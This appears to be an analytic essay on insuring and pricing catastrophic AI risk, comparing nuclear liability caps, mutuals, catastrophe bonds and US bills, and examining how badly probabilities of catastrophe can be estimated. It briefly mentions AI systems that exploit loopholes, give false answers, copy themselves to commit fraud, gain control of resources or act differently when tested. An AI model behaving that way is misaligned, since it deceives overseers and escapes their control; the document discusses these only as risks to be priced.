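When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover at most $60 million per nuclear plant. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Congress had this estimate when it added $500 million of public money and limited total liability to $560 million, 8% of the estimated property damage alone.

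*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the present limit as the maximum insurance available to the nuclear industry. The money comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all the reactors in the scheme, about 95 | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Above the limit | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed amount |

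Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which was correct until an inflation adjustment in 2023. Reactor owners don't post this money in advance. After an accident, they would pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The law limits what the owners owe and commits Congress to do whatever it judges necessary to compensate the public. That is less definite than Trout and colleagues' description of the government as covering the third layer. The original $500 million of public cover ended for large commercial reactors in 1982. By then, private insurers offered $160 million and 80 reactors could be charged $5 million each, together making up the $560 million.

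No American accident has drawn on the upper layers. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Japan's government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at ¥23.4 trillion, or roughly $150 billion, about a third of it for dismantling the plant. The remaining $100 billion or so is more than six times what the two American layers could pay.

European countries also combine private and public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that the Paris Convention on nuclear liability calls for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from governments jointly. It warns that a similar scheme for AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

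### Layers of cover for AI

Trout and colleagues propose a similar structure for AI, in which private companies cover the first layers of loss from a catastrophe and the government covers the rest. They don't say how large each layer should be.

They expect much of the private money to come from a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by the companies it insures. Each AI company would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would want them to be careful. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) suggests that such a mutual could enforce safety standards, review accidents and pool safety research. Dattani works for the same AI insurance company as Trout and has the same commercial interest.

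The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies will discipline one another. Owners who belong to its mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join an industry body that inspects their plants. Trout recounts that when one company ignored the inspectors' warnings, the inspectors went to its board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the mutual mainly insures its members' own plants, which they have good reason to protect anyway, whereas an AI mutual would have to make companies care about harm to strangers.

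It would also have far fewer members. If five AI companies shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, more than a quarter of Anthropic's cash and available credit in September 2026. The disaster would probably reduce the other members' income too.

Companies are unlikely to set up a strong mutual on their own. In his 2025 article, Trout recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. It would also forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure. A captive adds no outside money, and its owner has little reason to let it impose unwelcome rules. Trout notes that nuclear plants could not get insurance in the industry's early days until the government pressured insurers. Once insurers agreed to cover the plants, they made serious efforts to model the risks.

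CSIS also favors layers modeled on Price-Anderson, but recommends that Congress prepare the public backstop now and introduce it in stages.

### Making competitors pay the excess

Friedman proposes that other AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot, which also resembles the second nuclear layer. Friedman takes the idea from American state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims owed by a failed insurer.

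Such a scheme might encourage recklessness, since a company's competitors would pay for part of its disaster. Friedman's simplest answer is an "exhaustion threshold", under which competitors pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. The company then has as much to lose as it does now, and any cost beyond that falls on the industry instead of the victims. Competitors worried about a reckless company would have more reason to pressure it.

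Friedman worries, however, that bankrupting the company could do further harm. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful company might buy its assets and hire its staff. The law could instead make competitors pay the amount above a fixed sum or a set percentage of the company's resources, and treat their payments as loans that the company must repay.

Competitors can put pressure on a company only if they know what it is doing. AI companies guard their methods closely, and antitrust law may discourage them from making agreements about safety. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption. He also acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely found the first company liable.

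### Bonds sold to investors

Capital markets hold much more money than insurers do. Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that AI companies sell catastrophe bonds. If a specified AI disaster occurred, the investors' money would go toward compensation. The company would pay the investors each year for taking the risk.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is new and hard to judge, investors would also demand four to six times that amount as a reward for taking it. The yearly payment would then be

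2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money invested. If five companies paid $10 million a year each, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still a small fraction of a $125 billion disaster like Hurricane Katrina.

If the disaster happens, the investors lose their money, but the AI company does not. The bond therefore encourages the company to be careful only through its yearly cost. Reti and Weil would raise or lower that cost according to an independent safety rating for each company. A reliable rating would be difficult to create, but it could affect the company's behavior long before any disaster.

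The contract also has to state what counts as a disaster. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment but may be a poor sign of real harm. Reti and Weil suggest using such an event to move the money into escrow and a court ruling to release it.

Another 2026 proposal, for "AI risk bonds", lets each company write its own definition of the disaster. Its designers set aside the debate over extinction and focus on today's AI systems, including those that exploit loopholes in their instructions or persistently give false answers. They argue that no regulator could list every harmful behavior in advance. They expect investors to demand higher payments from companies whose definitions are too narrow or vague.

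Investors would probably dislike a vague definition of the disaster that triggers a payout, but they benefit from a narrow one. If a bond pays out only when an AI system disables three power grids on the same day, investors are very unlikely to lose their money and should accept a lower yearly payment. Companies and investors would both gain from leaving out likely disasters, so someone who represents the potential victims should set or approve the definition.

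### Bills on AI developers' liability

Some recent bills would limit developers' liability without asking them to post or insure anything. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers of advanced AI models from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), they could also qualify for the protection by accepting European Union safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill was still in committee in late March 2026.

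Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The bill covers accidents that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Weil called it "pretty indefensible", and another liability scholar, Anat Lior, said it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally.

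The bill effectively caps liability for the largest accidents at zero. A developer that was careless but not reckless could owe damages for seriously injuring 99 people and nothing for seriously injuring 100. Price-Anderson also protects companies from the largest losses, but only after reactor owners and their insurers have paid about $15 billion.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil lawsuits if they published their models' specifications. PYMNTS reported that doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain responsible for advice they gave with the help of AI. This bill does not require a stake or insurance either.

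Other proposals would increase developers' liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would hold developers liable for catastrophes even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. If several developers had contributed to the AI model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The summary mentions no cap and no duty to insure, so in practice victims could recover no more than the companies could pay. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

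The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports holding AI developers financially responsible and thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told her that those laws may be too weak and that courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between an AI system's developer and its user.

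### Who pays for the risk above the cap

The main objection to a cap is that it subsidizes dangerous activities. If a company and its backers pay at most L for a harm of H, the expected harm they leave to others is

p × (H − L).

With a $200 billion cap, a company would pay all of a $125 billion loss but only 1.25% of a $16 trillion one. For an extinction valued at $19 quadrillion, the share would be about 0.001%, and no one would be alive to collect it. If a company had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, others would bear almost all of the $19 billion in expected harm.

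Economists have estimated the subsidy that Price-Anderson gives nuclear power. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of producing the electricity.

Across 95 reactors, the estimates range from $57 million to about $2.1 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation. No insurer sells cover for losses above the cap, so there is no market price to check them against. On the lowest estimate, the cap appears to matter little for nuclear power, but that is not evidence about AI systems that might cause far greater harm.

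The government could remove the subsidy by charging a fee of p × (H − L) for its layer, much like Trout's indemnity fees. But calculating the fee requires the probability and harm figure that a capacity-based stake was meant to avoid. If H is much larger than L, the fee is almost as large as the whole expected harm.

Trout and colleagues point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit. That profit does not show that the fees were high enough, because an insurer covering a once-in-10,000-years disaster will probably make a profit for decades, even when charging a tenth of the right price.

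The government can also attach safety conditions to its promise to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest requiring better security and more disclosure from AI companies in return for public cover. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Insurers could not run these tests themselves, but they could use the scores to set premiums.

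American terrorism insurance is a warning against free government cover. After September 11, the government persuaded insurers to offer terrorism cover again by agreeing to share their losses from future attacks. Trout and colleagues call the program a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. Trout would give an AI program an expiry date or make companies carry more of the risk over time, as reactor owners did when they gradually replaced the government's $500 million of cover.

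Safety conditions do not depend on a dollar value for extinction, and the government can enforce them while everyone is alive.

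## Whether the probability of catastrophe can be estimated well enough

A fee for expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its dollar value, so a thousandfold error in either number makes the fee wrong by the same factor. If a company is charged $19 billion based on a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, but the true chance is one in 1,000, the fee should have been $19 trillion. The harm figure is partly a judgment about what matters, so a legislature can settle it by choosing one, but it cannot settle the probability that way.

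### Estimates for all AI

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They put three versions of a question about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, to different random groups:

| Possible cause | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
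| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet the surveyed researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. Wording can change estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question gave examples of unlikely events. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took the survey, and those who did are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

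In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who had done well on mostly short-term political and economic questions, spent several months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. A smaller project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and its skeptics at 0.12%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

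Past accuracy is little help in deciding whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that, once 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is probably too low by their own reasoning, because in a follow-up survey their median rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070.

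In May and June 2026, a newer panel estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Other recent figures do little to narrow the range. As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models one of Grace and colleagues' questions, but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence. Individual estimates range from effectively zero (AI researcher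 Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them.

The probability and the harm figure also have to describe the same event. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But they counted a financial loss of $100 billion, less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, as catastrophic. Multiplying their 10% by the harm from extinction would make the fee far too high.

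Even after collecting experts' estimates, a regulator would have to decide how to combine them. Suppose nine experts put a company's risk of causing extinction at one in a billion and a tenth puts it at 1%. The median is one in a billion, which gives a fee of $19 million. The average is 0.1%, which gives $19 trillion. If all ten experts are equally credible, the average is the right choice for calculating expected harm, but it makes almost the entire fee depend on one expert's estimate.

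### From all AI to one model

None of these surveys covered the risk from a single AI model, let alone a single agent. For a crude conversion, suppose that developers release 50 equally dangerous models a year and that the risk is spread evenly over 75 years, or over 100 years for Grace and colleagues' question about the next century.

| Source of estimate | Risk from all AI | Risk per model | Fee at $19 quadrillion |
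|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group of the 22 | 20% | 1 in 19,000 | $1 trillion |
| Grace and colleagues, median | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | $190 billion |
| Tournament experts | 3% | 1 in 125,000 | $150 billion |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 1 in a million | $19 billion |
| Skeptical group of the 22 | 0.12% | 1 in 3 million | $6 billion |

The highest fee is about 170 times the lowest, and that gap understates the problem because some models are more dangerous than others. If one model accounts for nearly all of a year's risk, its developer should pay 50 times the average and the other developers almost nothing. An agent that only trades wheat futures might add a risk of one in a trillion, or none.

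Several systems might also cause a catastrophe together. Suppose one company's model designs a virus, another company's agent orders the materials, and the attack needs both. Removing either system would remove the whole risk, so charging each company for all of it collects twice the expected harm. Splitting the charge gives each company too little reason to prevent the attack.

The size of a stake forfeited after a near miss depends only on how much more likely a near miss is than a catastrophe, which might be easier to judge. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimates for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The smaller event is therefore only 12 to 62 times as likely, compared with 1,000 near misses per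 catastrophe in Weil's more hopeful example. Less serious near misses, such as a $2 million fraud by an agent that copies itself, would presumably be more common, but the panel did not estimate them.

### The dispute over flu laboratories

Estimating the risk from one flu laboratory should be easier, because laboratories have kept records of infected workers for decades. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make viruses more dangerous, describes two attempts. In one, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used infection records from high-security laboratories to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic that kills between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year, although multiplying their lowest probability by their lowest death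 toll gives 200.

Ron Fouchier, who had done such experiments on H5N1 bird flu, started from the same data and allowed for his laboratory's special precautions. He concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. His probability is between 3 million and 33 million times smaller than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. For a pandemic that kills 10 million people, with each life valued at the OECD's $2.7 million, the yearly fee would be between $2.7 billion and $27 billion on their estimate and about $800 on his.

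Some of the gap is reasonable, because Fouchier was describing one careful laboratory and a fee has to be lower for careful laboratories. But he also had an interest in defending his own research, and no accident record could confirm a rate of once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. A rate that low must depend on multiplying the assumed failure rates of several safeguards, and one lapse, such as a worker hiding a fever, could defeat more than one of them.

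Gryphon Scientific, the US government's consultant, had no such experiments to defend and put the yearly chance that an accident anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That range spans a factor of 50, which is far better than a disagreement by a factor of millions. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, later called for more basic research on laboratory accidents.

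### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists had no accident records when they considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York might destroy the Earth. The fear was that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn all the matter around it into more of the same. Theory suggested this could not happen. Two groups of physicists also argued from experience that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon and stars. One group calculated that the risk over RHIC's ten-year run was below two in 100 million and called this bound safe.

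In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied one group's bound on the risk of catastrophe from the RHIC collider, one in 50 million, by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious bound, one in 100,000, gave 60,000 expected deaths. In an earlier version of its paper, that group had described a risk bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such remarks after Kent objected, but he believed that the government had already approved RHIC partly because of the original paper.

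These bounds are only upper limits on the risk, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. A regulator would still have to set a fee. If extinction is valued at $19 quadrillion, the two bounds give fees of $380 million and $190 billion, while the theoretical arguments suggest a fee of zero.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that the first atomic bomb test went ahead because the chance of a global catastrophe was slightly below three in a million. Kent found nothing in the scientific analysis that could have produced this figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, suggested that Compton had made it up.

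Even a careful calculation gives the probability of disaster only if its reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. The fee rises from $19 million to $19 billion.

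Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a safety argument is not pessimistic. One safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Other researchers did find a flaw after RHIC had been running for five years. They pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if collisions like RHIC's usually destroyed planets, only people on the surviving planets would exist to study the question. The corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

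A flawed calculation can overstate a risk or understate it, but when the calculated risk is almost zero, correcting a flaw will nearly always raise it. Independent arguments for safety help, because all of them would have to fail before the conclusion lost its support. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued separately that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

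Companies therefore could not reduce their fees to nearly zero just by submitting calculations that show a tiny risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Geneva collider, far smaller than any realistic chance of a mistake in the calculation. But the minimum fee would then depend on guesses about the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. If each is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the $19 billion fee falls to about $200 million.

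### Estimating each step toward a disaster

Nuclear engineers break an accident into steps, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing, and estimate the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to do the same for AI. Modelers choose a scenario and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much harm would follow. They then use tests of an AI model and expert judgment to estimate how much the model would change each number.

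Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, and each has to complete five steps with a 10% chance of success at each. The expected number of successful attacks per year is 10 × 0.1⁵, or one every 10,000 years. If an AI model raises the chance at every step to 20%, the rate becomes about one every 300 years. The difference is the risk the model adds, and the general surveys do not measure it.

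Small errors multiply. If the modelers are wrong by a factor of two at every step, in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 32 after five steps and about 1,000 after ten.

The steps' chances of success are also correlated, because an AI model that is good at helping with one step is often good at helping with the others. If each of five steps independently has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If the steps instead all succeed or all fail together, the attack has a 50% chance. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume the steps are independent.

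Risk estimation is most developed for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines records of past attacks with hacking tests and expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues report that it found AI increased the danger across the types of attack it studied. Even here, sources disagree about how much past attacks cost and rarely record whether AI helped. There are no past cases of an AI system escaping human control on which to base an estimate.

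Researchers cannot check a model of an unprecedented catastrophe against real cases, but they can check parts of it, for instance by comparing how well novices complete a hacking task with and without AI. Such trials could correct the estimate for one step, but they would not reveal a scenario the modelers had overlooked. Several of the 22 experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that, for this reason, many current methods give only a lower bound. Tests can also mislead if an AI system recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently.

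Risk models may show the same safeguard helping most even when their estimates of total risk differ greatly. That is useful to a regulator who sets safety conditions, but setting a fee requires an estimate of the total risk.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout's plan for indemnity fees relies on a survey of experts, who need a reason to answer honestly. Ordinary forecasting contests pay people after the event, which would be impossible after extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists slow feedback on accuracy as one reason such contests suit these questions badly. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids the wait by scoring people against one another's answers.

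Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns points if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose the question is whether a training run has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If 30% say yes but the typical prediction was 20%, the scores are

yes: ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
no: ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13.

Experts also earn points for predicting the split accurately.

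Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who privately considers the run dangerous might guess that 35% of the others do too, while one who considers it safe might guess that 15% consider it dangerous. The worried expert therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, so "yes" is their best answer. The same reasoning leads the expert who considers the run safe to answer "no".

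The Bayesian Truth Serum has worked on questions about people's own conduct. In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about bad research practices, and told some of them that truthful answers, as scored by this method, would increase a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. But those psychologists knew whether they had falsified data, whereas no expert knows the probability of extinction. If all the experts share a mistake, the method rewards them for reporting it sincerely.

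It also works only if the experts' rewards outweigh their other interests. Suppose the fee depends on the average estimate of 100 experts, and that average is one in a million. An expert who changes an answer from one in a million to zero saves the company $190 million. If that expert owns shares in the company, a survey payment of a few thousand dollars is unlikely to matter. Several such experts could also coordinate their answers. Trout could exclude people with a financial interest, but many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them.

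The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related method, rewarding people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Those who did this well generally gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the best fifth put AI extinction risk by 2100 at 0.24% instead of 3%, but that fifth was five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

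### Who would distort the estimate

If a fee depends on the estimated probability of catastrophe, a company that finds a new way its system could cause one has to pay more. With extinction valued at $19 quadrillion, each additional one-in-a-billion chance of it adds $19 million to the fee. The company would save money by not disclosing such dangers or not looking for them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such scenarios, but this protection would also have to shield them from the higher fee, at least for a while.

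Some participants wanted developers, who have the most information, to produce the first risk model and outsiders to challenge it. They also thought that no organization should both work for a developer and audit it. Outsiders can have their own interests too; a competitor, for instance, would gain from exaggerating the danger. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate, and wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone calculated the actual one. This would make it harder to change the standard to suit the result, though a company could still skew its calculation to meet the standard.

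### Decisions that need only a rough number

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable in managing risk. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to choose between launching and delaying.

A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would halve an AI system's risk of causing extinction. With extinction valued at $19 quadrillion, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above about one in 10 million. One official might put the risk at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million. Fees based on their estimates would differ by a factor of 100, but both officials would require the safeguard.
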